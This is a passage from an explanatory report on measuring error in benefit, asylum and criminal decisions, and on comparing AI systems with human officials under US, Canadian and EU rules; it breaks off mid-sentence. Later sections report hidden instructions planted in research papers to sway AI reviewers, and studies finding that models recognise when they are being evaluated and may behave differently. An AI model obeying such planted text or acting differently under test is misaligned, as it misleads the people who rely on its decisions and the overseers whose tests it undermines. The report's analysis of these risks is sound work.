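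Even among appeals, the success rate depends on which cases are counted. The immigration and asylum tribunal closed about 17,000 cases of all kinds in April to June 2026, but judges decided only 7,500 of them. They allowed 38% of those, or about 17% of all closed cases. Of all closed cases, 29% were withdrawn, 17% failed because nobody had paid the fee, and 9% were invalid or late. A withdrawal can mean that the applicant gave up or that the Home Office dropped its refusal, so the 17% success rate probably leaves out some people who got what they wanted. The share that failed over the fee rose from 9% to 17% in a year, which is a change in who gets a hearing and has nothing to do with whether the refusals were right.

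Asylum judges also decide a different question from PIP tribunals, which is whether the person would be in danger if returned now. Someone whom officials rightly refused in 2024 could win an appeal in 2026 because a war had since started. For these reasons, the lower reversal rate in asylum cases is not evidence that the Home Office makes better decisions than the DWP.

### Innocent people on death row

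Criminal appeals are even less useful for measuring error, at least in the United States. They generally deal with procedural mistakes and rarely clear anyone, as *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains. Exonerations usually come after the ordinary appeals have ended and result from compelling new evidence.

The National Registry of Exonerations, which collects US cases from 1989 onwards, counts people as exonerated if the authorities have officially declared them innocent or relieved them of all the legal consequences of a conviction, according to Wrongful Convictions Blog's *The National Registry of Exonerations Releases Grim, Eye-Opening Report* (2021). This is a legal definition, and *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* points out that not everyone in the Registry has clear external proof of innocence. DNA offers such proof in a minority of cases.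 By January 2019 the Registry had 2,364 exonerations, while the Innocence Project, which counts only people cleared by DNA, had 362.

Dividing exonerations by convictions would give a misleadingly low error rate, because nobody re-examines most convictions. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien, Hu and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem for one small group. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of US prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations, most likely because lawyers and courts look much harder for mistakes when someone faces execution.

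US courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004 the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. That figure understates the rate of wrongful convictions for two reasons. Many of the others had not been on death row for long, and 2,675 had left it for an ordinary prison sentence. Exonerations were much rarer among people who had left, because far fewer people were looking for flaws in the same trial evidence.

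Gross and colleagues therefore asked how many would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients drop out before their outcomes are known. Roughly, it calculates the chance of exoneration in each period among the people still under threat at that point, then combines the periods.

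In a hypothetical group of 1,000 prisoners on death row, the authorities exonerate 10 in the first ten years, and courts then move 500 others to ordinary prison sentences. The authorities exonerate another 10 of the remaining 490 in the next ten years. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Survival analysis puts the chance of exoneration at 1% in the first period and 10 in 490, or about 2%, in the second. The chance of not being exonerated in either period is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, so the estimated exoneration rate is about 3%.

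With the real data, the estimate was 4.1% after 21 years under threat of execution, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. That interval accounts only for chance variation. The estimate could also be wrong if its assumptions fail, most importantly the assumption that people who left death row would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed.

This is unlikely to be exactly true. Courts and governors who doubt someone's guilt are more inclined to spare that person's life, so people whose death sentences were reduced to prison terms probably included a higher share of innocent people than average, which would make 4.1% too low. The 943 people whom states had executed by the end of 2004 probably included a lower share, since an approaching execution tends to attract a last round of scrutiny, and that would make the estimate too high. Gross and colleagues argue that the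 first effect is larger, partly because nearly three times as many people had their sentences reduced as were executed.

The 4.1% estimate also has to use exoneration as a stand-in for innocence. A few exonerated people may be guilty, but there are probably more innocent people who could never prove it, even after decades on death row. This is the main reason for saying "at least" 4.1%. I find the argument convincing, although nobody can check it directly. The estimate counts only people who did not commit the crime, so it leaves out defendants who killed someone but deserved a lesser conviction, as well as guilty people whom a jury acquitted.

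### Ordinary convictions

Nobody has a comparable figure for ordinary convictions, and applying the 4.1% to them would be a guess. The method needs a group whose cases many capable people keep re-examining for decades. Someone convicted of burglary may finish the sentence before anyone would take up the case. Many defendants also plead guilty, sometimes because the offer is too good to risk a trial, and a guilty plea leaves little evidence to re-examine. The true rate for ordinary convictions could be higher or lower than on death row, because murders put police under great pressure to find a culprit, but capital defendants also get more careful trials than most.

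The available count covers only mistakes that came to light. As of April 6, 2026, the Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, according to its annual report as quoted by the blog Smith Forensic (2026). This is the lowest total in any of its annual reports since the one that gave 87 for 2013. The 2025 total will certainly rise. The previous report gave 147 exonerations for 2024, and the Registry has since found another 11 from that year.

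Even after such additions, the annual count of exonerations is a poor guide to how often courts convict innocent people. In 2022 the count included 105 drug cases, 99 of them from Cook County, Illinois. One discovery, such as an officer who planted drugs, can overturn dozens of old convictions at once, and the total will drop when those cases run out.

The convictions behind any year's exonerations are also old. People exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to imprisonment, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *April 2025 newsletter* (2025). The 2,795 people in the Registry by June 2021 had lost 25,000 years in total, or about nine years each. The wait for exoneration can be longer than the time in prison, because some people are released years before they are cleared. By comparison, the average social security appeal in the UK took 37 weeks.

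Neither average includes innocent people who are still waiting to be exonerated or who died before they were. If the authorities stopped investigating all the old and difficult cases, the average delay would fall, and they would appear to be correcting errors faster.

### Using these records

Appeals and exonerations can give a minimum error rate if the correcting body was right and judged the original decision on the facts at the time it was made. The 3% for PIP roughly meets this condition. The asylum figure doesn't, because judges consider the danger at the time of the hearing. For US death sentences, the 117 exonerations give a minimum of about 1.6%, while the 4.1% also depends on the survival analysis.

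Appeal figures can also reveal a trend, if the rules on appealing and the agency's willingness to settle stay much the same. The DWP granted 46.4% of new PIP claims in July 2024 and 35.8% in July 2026, according to LBC's *PIP claims balloon to record high* (2026), and new PIP appeals rose by 52% in the year to April–June 2026. More refusals would produce more appeals even if every additional refusal were correct, but the additional appeals should then mostly fail, and the reversal rate at PIP hearings should fall from its current 67%. If the rate holds steady while the number of hearings rises, the DWP is probably refusing more people who qualify. Appeals take months to reach a hearing, so it is too early to tell whether this is happening.

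A collection of known errors can be more useful than an error rate for finding causes. *European exonerations* examines 144 cases and finds false confessions in 35% of them, false accusations or perjury in 33%, misleading forensic evidence in 25%, and flawed eyewitness identification in 24%. About a third of the cases had more than one of these problems. These categories give police and courts a sensible list of things to check, but the percentages may not hold for wrongful convictions that nobody has discovered. A false confession that DNA later contradicts is much easier to expose than an honest witness's mistaken identification. Only 12 of the 144 cases involved an official body set up to review convictions, so which errors came to light depended mostly on what individual lawyers could prove. In the US Registry, false confessions featured in only 12% of cases up to early 2019. It is hard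 to know how much of the difference reflects police practice and how much reflects which cases people manage to reopen.

None of these records gives an overall error rate. Suppose the benefit office from the earlier example, whose staff get 10% of claims wrong, had only its appeal statistics, which matched those for PIP. An AI system that got 6% of claims wrong would look twice as bad as the staff if the office took 3% as their error rate, and more than ten times better if it used the 65% of hearings that claimants won.

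## Comparing an AI system with a human institution, and where the comparison fails

A benefit office can't directly compare even a reliable 10% error rate for its staff with the 6% that a developer reports for an AI system. The two figures may come from different claims, and different reviewers may have defined error differently. The office should have its staff and the system decide the same cases, though some differences between people and software will still matter.

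### Designing a fair comparison

The office could draw a random sample of real claims, remove the original decisions, and give the same files to its staff and to the AI system. If the true error rates are 10% and 6%, the office would need about 720 decisions from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

Reviewers then assess the decisions without knowing who or what made them. Salinas (2026) describes such a review in contract law teaching. Instructors and language models answered the same questions, and instructors then compared pairs of answers blind, choosing the one they would rather give a student and marking any that would do harm. Reviewers of benefit decisions would have to judge whether a decision was correct rather than whether they preferred it. Staff and the AI system should also record their decisions on the same short form,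 because reviewers may recognise a model's long and polished prose.

Having another model do the marking would save money, but the results would be hard to trust. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) used three models to mark legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. All three ranked the tested approaches in the same order, but their marks followed a pattern the models shared rather than the judgment of human annotators.

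A blind test of judges on identical files is more practical than *The Judge Variable* (2025) claims. The paper argues that judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent, but about 50 US federal judges took part in a 1974 sentencing exercise, and others have joined more recent experiments. An agency should find it even easier to recruit its own staff.

Comparing officials with an AI system on identical files puts the officials at a disadvantage, because in practice they can also telephone the claimant. UK tribunals often overturn disability benefit decisions because of spoken evidence, which would not be in the file. The office therefore also needs to compare the two processes as a whole, including interviews, human review of AI drafts, and appeals.

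The two comparisons can give opposite results. If appeals correct half of the staff's errors, the staff's error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If appeals correct only a tenth of the AI system's errors, perhaps because its refusals look so thorough that fewer people challenge them, its error rate falls only from 6% to 5.4%. Out of 100,000 claims, the AI process would make 4,000 fewer mistakes at the start but leave 400 more people with a wrong decision after appeals.

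### When nobody can observe the outcome

Reviewers can work out whether a refused claimant qualified, because the answer depends on the law and on facts that already exist. Decisions based on predictions are harder to check. A US judge who sets bail has to predict whether the defendant will return for trial. The court finds out whether the prediction was right only if the defendant is released, so nobody can count the people whom the judge jailed needlessly.

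An algorithm trained on released defendants has the same gap. It may rate a jailed man as safe because released men with similar records came back to court, even though the judge jailed him for something missing from the data, such as a threat he made in the courtroom.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets around this using New York City records from 2008 to 2013. The method relies on similar defendants having come before judges who differed greatly in leniency. For example, a lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge 800 of a similar 1,000. The outcomes of all 900 are known. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the 900, and the researchers treat them as jailed. That leaves 800 releases with known outcomes to compare with the strict judge's 800.

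The algorithm chose better than the judges did. In a broader simulation, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The comparison does not cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. No judge used the algorithm, so the study could not measure what judges would have done with its advice.

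*Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models' rankings of homeless households with caseworkers' real decisions about intensive housing help. Both the rankings and the official scores that caseworkers were supposed to use were poor predictors of who received help. Because the records don't show who would have benefited most, we can't tell from the disagreement whether the models or the caseworkers chose better.

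A developer who claims that a predictive system is accurate should have to explain where the outcome data for refused or jailed people came from. For an ordinary eligibility decision, reviewers can find the correct answer by examining the case again.

### Language models and judges on the same cases

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports one of the broadest recent experimental studies. Katz and Zamir wrote short fictional cases in which following the legal rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular circumstances. Across six experiments, they collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals (including judges), and three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

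People weighed the rule against the circumstances. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but had little effect on the models. The models' answers also varied far less than the people's.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) found something similar by giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, whose decisions depended strongly on precedent. Law students had responded much as GPT-4o did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner has since described another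 experiment, on which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. He said the judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

Whether the models did better depends on what the law requires. If the law makes sympathy irrelevant, the judges who gave way to it erred. But a rule that excuses a late claim for "good cause" requires attention to the claimant's circumstances, and a model that ignored them would misapply the law. A benefit office might reasonably want more rule-following than a criminal court does.

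Greater consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Because the correct sentence is unknown, the study used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models came closer to this average than individual judges did, and the study presents this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

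A model whose sentences are closer to the judges' average than most judges' sentences are is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years in the same case, an average of 8, while a model always gives 10. The model is 2 years from that average, and the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. But if the right sentence was 5 years, the model was wrong by 5 years and the judges by only 3.4 on average.

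A model can give consistent answers that are far from people's views. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings.

These experiments tested how models and people respond to invented written cases, in which nobody could ask for more evidence or appeal, so they don't show how an agency would perform with either. Developers have since released newer models, so an agency would have to repeat the tests with the version it plans to use.

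### Errors that fall on the same people

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that occur every time the same kind of case comes up, because one system, or copies of it, made all the decisions. Researchers call the wider situation *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model.

Suppose 8,000 people each apply to three programmes, each of which must decide whether the applicant is disabled. Each decision-maker gets 5% of cases wrong. If they err independently, all three will be wrong about one person on average (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000). If they are copies of one model that gives the same answer to the same file, all three will be wrong about 400 people (1 in 20).

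| | Three independent deciders | Three copies of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions, out of 24,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People with at least one wrong decision | about 1,141 | 400 |
| People with three wrong decisions | 1 | 400 |

The error rate is 5% in both columns. The copies harm fewer people, but they leave 400 people with no alternative. An appeal decided by a copy of the original system fails in the same way.

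Buying models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models chose the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Suppose each model wrongly fails 1 person in 20. If a second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, and a third repeated half of those, all three would fail 1 person in 80, which is 100 times the figure for independent deciders. In hiring, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases to unequal rates of "systemic exclusion", in which every employer rejects the same applicant.

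Models may also share one reading of an ambiguous standard on which people disagree. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had 26 models and three human examiners mark essays from the Thai bar exam. The marking rules didn't cover answers that reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the range of the two more lenient examiners, and none reproduced the third examiner's stricter reading.

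Having several models discuss a case does not reliably correct their errors. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites research by Gu and colleagues on 3,600 medical cases, in which groups of AI agents sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer because they shared a weakness. Discussion suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24–38% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Human decision-makers aren't independent either. Officials learn from the same manual, and an appeal officer may defer to a colleague, so the figure of 1 in 8,000 makes human institutions look better than they are too. Models also don't always agree. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether a party should break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper. On identical facts, one model recommended breaking it 3.9% of the time and another always did. The models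 disagreed about values rather than about a right answer, but their disagreement shows that choosing a different model can completely change the result.

An agency can measure the overlap in errors by giving the proposed second decider, human or software, files on which re-review has found the first system wrong and counting how many of the errors recur. A standard should require this count before an agency treats the second decision as an independent check.

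### Speed and volume

*Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared AI models with people at checking lawyers' invoices, a private-sector task with clear rules. People took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice, and the fastest model took 3.6. The best human reviewers were right on 72% of invoices and the best models on 92%. A person with the best human speed and accuracy would check about 19 invoices an hour and get five wrong, while a model with the best model speed and accuracy would check 1,000 and get 80 wrong.

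A company has a fixed number of invoices to check, so the more accurate reviewer will make fewer mistakes overall, however fast it works. The same is true of a benefit office, where claimants determine the number of claims. But speed increases the number of errors when it lets an agency start cases it would otherwise have left alone. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud, many of whom lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. Robodebt also raised debts that officials might never have pursued by hand. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) includes both in its list of 30 disputes over government benefits, along with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned.

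Speed also leaves less time to notice a fault. In an office that decides 400 claims a day, a fault that wrongly refuses 2% of them will harm eight people daily. If the office uses its new system to clear a backlog of 100,000 claims overnight, the same fault will produce 2,000 wrong refusals before the first complaint arrives. A reasonable standard would limit how many decisions a new version of the system may issue before people have checked a sample, and would set a lower limit for debts and penalties that the agency initiates.

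### Learning to exploit a fixed system

Claimants and their advisers can learn what a single system responds to, and what they learn will work on every case it handles. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable assessment. A claimant could hide similar text in a medical letter.

An adviser could influence an AI system more subtly, without a trick, by drafting a claim in ten ways, running each version through a similar model at home and submitting the most successful. People already use the necessary tools. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by software as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, although such software makes mistakes.

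*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups as legal decision-makers, varying their size, how much reasoning they did, and whether the public could download their weights. Public weights matter because anyone with a copy can practise persuading the model without the agency noticing.

Lawyers study human judges too, and people who know the system benefit. Two Social Security judges in the same office can grant claims at such different rates that a lawyer who could steer a case to the more lenient one would have little need for careful wording. Learning the rules can also be legitimate. A claimant who finds out that the office needs to know how far she can walk, and then tells it truthfully, makes the decision more accurate.

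The agency therefore needs to test whether changes in wording can alter the result when the relevant facts stay the same. It can have testers rewrite real claims in different styles and add hidden instructions, then count how many outcomes change. It should also verify important facts with employers or doctors, because these tests do not show whether a claim is true.

### Unfamiliar errors

Supervisors know from long experience what officials get wrong, such as mistyping a wage or missing a deadline. A language model can fail in ways that supervisors' checks were not designed to catch.

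Afane and colleagues tested one such failure with training materials from Colorado's labour department. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and left critical facts out of 56% of them, so that a competent official would ask for more information before deciding. Four AI systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and Google's NotebookLM) received the same laws and guidance. They were right 84–90% of the time when the facts were complete, but when facts were missing they withheld a decision in only 15% of cases on average. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, none of which contained a disqualifying fact.

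An agency that tested these systems only on complete files would have concluded that they were nearly 90% accurate. No human officials took the test, so it doesn't show how much better they would have done.

Fluent writing makes such failures harder to spot. When models took the exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber, their written judgments cited provisions that don't exist. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) quotes the examiners' warning that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The study of European Court of Human Rights cases found almost no correlation between how comprehensive a model's reasoning was and whether it predicted the court's decision correctly (0.08 across 60 answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

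Williams distinguishes errors in a text, such as an invented citation, from omissions. A reviewer can look up the citation, but can find a missing document only by redoing the work, because nothing in the text points to it. He also notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. A tool with a 6% error rate could thus be worse than one with a 10% rate if its errors were more harmful or harder to catch.

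Unfamiliar errors can sometimes be corrected. Afane and colleagues built a system that lists what the law requires, matches each requirement to a fact in the file, checks the matches, and then decides. It was right on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. Simply instructing GPT 5.2 to withhold a decision when facts were missing worked less well. Its accuracy on incomplete cases rose from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it withheld decisions it should have made.

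Afane and colleagues removed facts cleanly and acknowledge that real files are messier. Tests should therefore include files with missing pages and contradictory accounts, in roughly the proportions the office receives. Reviewers should also work from the original documents for at least some of the sample, without reading the AI's version first.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

A test predicts how a system will perform in ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. Language models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as increasingly common and a growing problem for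 testing before release. A model that behaves more carefully when its input looks like a test will get a score that overstates how well it performs in ordinary use.

Most of this evidence comes from safety tests, whose scenarios often look contrived. It doesn't establish that a model would decide a benefit claim differently in a test, and a test that uses a real claim in its normal format gives the model little sign that it is being tested. People also change their behaviour in tests. The judges in the 1974 exercise knew that their answers would send nobody to prison.

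For benefit systems, the more common explanation is probably that the developer tested clean, typed files, while the office receives crooked scans. Whatever the cause, the agency should treat results from before launch as provisional and re-review a random sample of live decisions. If the error rate was 6% in testing and is 9% in live cases, the agency should use the 9% figure and find out why the two differ.

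### What agencies can do with software but not with staff

An inspector may suspect that officials treat claimants with foreign names worse. She can't ask an official to decide the same claim again under a different name, because the official will remember the file. She needs many officials, so that each version can go to different ones. The war crimes experiment had to divide 31 judges among its four versions, which left about eight for each. A model that keeps no memory between runs can decide all four versions hundreds of times.

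Such reruns can show that changing a name changes the result, which is strong evidence of a fault even if nobody can explain what happened inside the model. The inspector must run each variant several times, using the agency's model version and instructions. She should also change details that stand in for a name, such as a place of birth, because removing the name alone may hide the problem.

Tests of software can also be far larger. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes how a researcher named Chen put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to see whether they interpret legal text as ordinary readers do, and concluded that they don't. At that scale, a tester can examine rare combinations, such as a disabled claimant with two part-time jobs and an overseas pension, which might turn up once or twice in a sample of 1,000. Establishing the right answers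 takes the most work, but a tester who changes only an irrelevant fact between two cases doesn't need them, because the two answers should match.

A single correction to an AI system can reach every office at once. The Colorado redesign raised the share of incomplete cases in which Sonnet 4.5 held off deciding from 8% to 89%, without retraining the model. Officials, by contrast, have to learn a correction one by one, and some will forget it or disagree with it. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, years of quality review made no measurable difference to how its decisions fared in court.

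A bad correction also takes effect everywhere at once, as the result for GPT 5.2 on complete cases suggests. The agency should keep a large set of solved cases and rerun the system on them after every change, including changes that seem unrelated. Caputo suggests, more speculatively, that research on models' inner workings may one day allow checks on the substance of a decision that nobody could perform on a human administrator, but no current standard should depend on that possibility.

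### Punishment

An official who decides carelessly may lose a promotion or a job, but a model has no career or savings, and a threat in its instructions is only more text. Someone might conclude that a human decision is safer because the official has something to lose.

That assumes officials face consequences, and many don't. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing was immune from her lawsuit. Punishment can also encourage people to hide mistakes, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals may have done to protect its accuracy rate.

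Penalties can still affect an AI system through the organisations that run and sell it. Under the new food assistance rules, for example, states will pay more if their error rates are high, whether caseworkers or software made the mistakes. A standard for an AI system should therefore set consequences for an organisation that can correct the system.

### The legitimacy of the decider

Some people would object even to an AI judge that never made a mistake. In their view, a decision to take away someone's liberty or income has authority only if a person has deliberated over it and can answer for it. Avery (2026) writes of "essential deliberation" and of a "first-person deficit" in AI. Paar (2026) grants that AI can sound like a judge in every respect but denies that it can effectively take on the role. In his University of Chicago Law School lecture, Posner said that in evenly balanced cases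 he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

A lower error rate doesn't answer this objection. The objection is weaker for routine work, because few people mind a computer adding up wages, and Social Security already uses a grid to settle some disability claims from a few facts about the claimant. It is strongest in Mashaw's borderline cases, where two answers are defensible, neither can be chosen on grounds of accuracy, and the person who loses may reasonably want to know that somebody considered the case.

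The objection also applies to some decisions that a person signs. If Nevada's tool writes a ruling and a referee approves it after ten minutes, whether anyone deliberated depends on what the referee did in that time. A law that requires only a human signature may not satisfy anyone who raises this objection.

A legislature can reasonably reserve certain decisions for people on these grounds. It should then give legitimacy as its reason, and should not claim that people are more accurate unless someone has measured it. If the AI process would have made fewer errors, more claimants will get a wrong decision because of that choice, and the legislature should know roughly how many more.

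## Setting how much error is acceptable

Where a legislature hasn't reserved a decision for people, someone has to settle how many and what kinds of mistakes an AI system may make. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours wastes a claimant's afternoon, while a system that wrongly recommends refusing her disability benefit can lead to her losing her home. Laws on public AI therefore sort systems by the harm their errors could cause and set duties for each category.

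### One denial under three laws

Suppose a system reads a disability claim and the medical evidence, then recommends that an official deny the claim.

US federal agencies would apply memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It classes AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on rights or safety. A decision can have several principal bases, so the AI output need not be the only one. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, so an official's signature alone doesn't exempt it from the rules. The memorandum also presumes that AI used to decide requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing.

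Canada's rules are broader, covering any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Veterans Affairs Canada published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* even for a tool that only summarises veterans' disability claims for the staff who decide them. A US agency could plausibly argue that such a summary is not a principal basis for any decision.

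The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, based partly on whether people can recover from a decision. Level I effects are typically brief and reversible, Level III effects are ongoing and hard to reverse, and Level IV effects are permanent. Denying a benefit that someone lives on seems to fit Level III, because a back payment can't undo months without an income.

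The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses a questionnaire to set a system's impact level. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 52 for effects on people and 55 for data. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for those can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 of the 169 risk points would score 56%, which is Level III. With the deduction it would score 48%, which is Level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision.

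The harm to a wrongly refused claimant is the same whatever safeguards the department has promised, so a measure of stakes should leave those safeguards out. Under the tool's instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about its system can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has investigated its own.

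The EU's AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. It exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work and don't profile people, but recommending a denial goes well beyond preparation. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including this one, until December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2, 2028. The amending law entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

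Here is what each set of rules would require for the disability system, assuming that Canada puts it in Level III:

| | US memorandum | Canadian directive (2023 text) | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Testing and an impact assessment, which an uninvolved reviewer in the agency checks | Bias testing, a published impact assessment, expert review and the deputy head's approval | Testing and documentation by the provider, and a fundamental rights assessment by the public body |
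| Human role | Trained operators and oversight suited to the use | A person makes the final decision | Competent people oversee the system and can override it |
| For the claimant | Timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate | Notice, an explanation of the denial and information on how to challenge it | Notice, and an explanation on request |
| Permitted error rate | None stated | None stated | None stated, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy |

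US agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the tax agency lacked impact assessments for two of the five high-impact uses an inspector examined. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, even though a pilot can also wrongly refuse a claimant.

Canada amended its directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, added accuracy to what departments must test before launch. The older text mentioned accurate data but required departments to test the system itself only for bias and other unfair influences.

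None of the three sets a maximum error rate. The US memorandum calls for high-impact AI to perform at "an appropriate level", and the EU law calls for an appropriate level of accuracy. This vagueness is understandable, because a single number would be hard to justify for uses as different as medical devices and visa applications. But it leaves each public body to choose its own standard. The memorandum does give agencies a starting point by requiring their impact assessments to compare the AI's expected benefit with existing processes and consider the effects of not using it.

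### Rival standards

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, make the best-known case for comparing AI with human decision-making. They argue that government already runs on algorithms of a kind, in the form of human brains and the procedures that organise them. People get tired, forget things, hold prejudices and defer to their colleagues, and nobody can inspect their reasoning directly. So an agency should ask whether the existing process or AI works better for a particular task, and switch to AI only if doing so would demonstrably improve on the status quo.

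A more lenient version requires only that the AI be no worse than the human baseline. This is defensible if the system is also much faster or cheaper, since claimants benefit from quick answers. But an agency can pass such a test by checking too few cases to detect a difference. If staff err in 10 of 100 cases and the AI errs in 14, the difference could easily be chance, and the agency might announce that it had found no evidence that the AI is worse. The agency should instead have to show that the AI is not worse by more than a stated amount, as drug companies do when they claim that a cheaper medicine works as well as an established one. To rule out an increase of more than two percentage points over a 10% error rate, it would need about 2,800 decisions by staff and 2,800 by the AI, assuming the two are equally accurate.

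Others want AI to beat people by a margin. Performance often drops between testing and live use, and one system can repeat the same mistake for everyone in the same position. The public may also demand a margin. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed people in China and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be acceptable.

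Waiting for a large margin can cause harm, though. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled the introduction of self-driving cars and found that allowing them when they were 10% safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. If the benefit office required the AI to make at most half as many errors as staff, the limit would be 5%. The office would then reject an AI with a 6% error rate and make 4,000 more errors a year than it would have made with the AI. A margin should be large enough to cover the uncertainty in the tests, but a larger one is hard to justify.

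A fixed ceiling, like the 6% threshold that Congress set for food assistance payments, doesn't change with the performance of staff, and claimants and auditors can understand it without studying staff error rates. But if a 6% ceiling applied only to AI, a system with a 7% error rate would be illegal, while staff with a 10% error rate could keep deciding the same claims. A ceiling makes more sense if it applies to the task, whether staff or AI perform it.

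The strictest proposal would bar AI wherever a wrong decision cannot be undone. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adopted by its member states, is less strict and says that a human should make the final decision when the outcome is irreversible, difficult to reverse, or a matter of life and death. Restricting AI in these cases limits the damage that a new and poorly understood system can do, but not the damage people do. US courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and if an AI system could reliably spot such mistakes, excluding it would be perverse.

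"Irreversible" also needs a definition. An appeal body can formally reverse a benefit refusal, but the claimant may have lost her home long before then. Institutions may do better to apply the rule to particular outputs than to whole systems. For example, an office could let the AI approve claims, because the office can stop a mistaken payment later, but require a person to make every refusal.

### Weighing wrongful denials against wrongful awards

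All these standards need some way to count errors of different kinds. In the benefit office, staff get 10,000 of 100,000 claims wrong. Suppose half of these are wrongful denials and half are wrongful awards. The AI system gets 6,000 wrong, all of them wrongful denials, so it makes fewer mistakes than staff but refuses 1,000 more people who qualify.

To compare the two, the office can give each wrongful award a cost of 1 and decide how many times worse a wrongful denial is:

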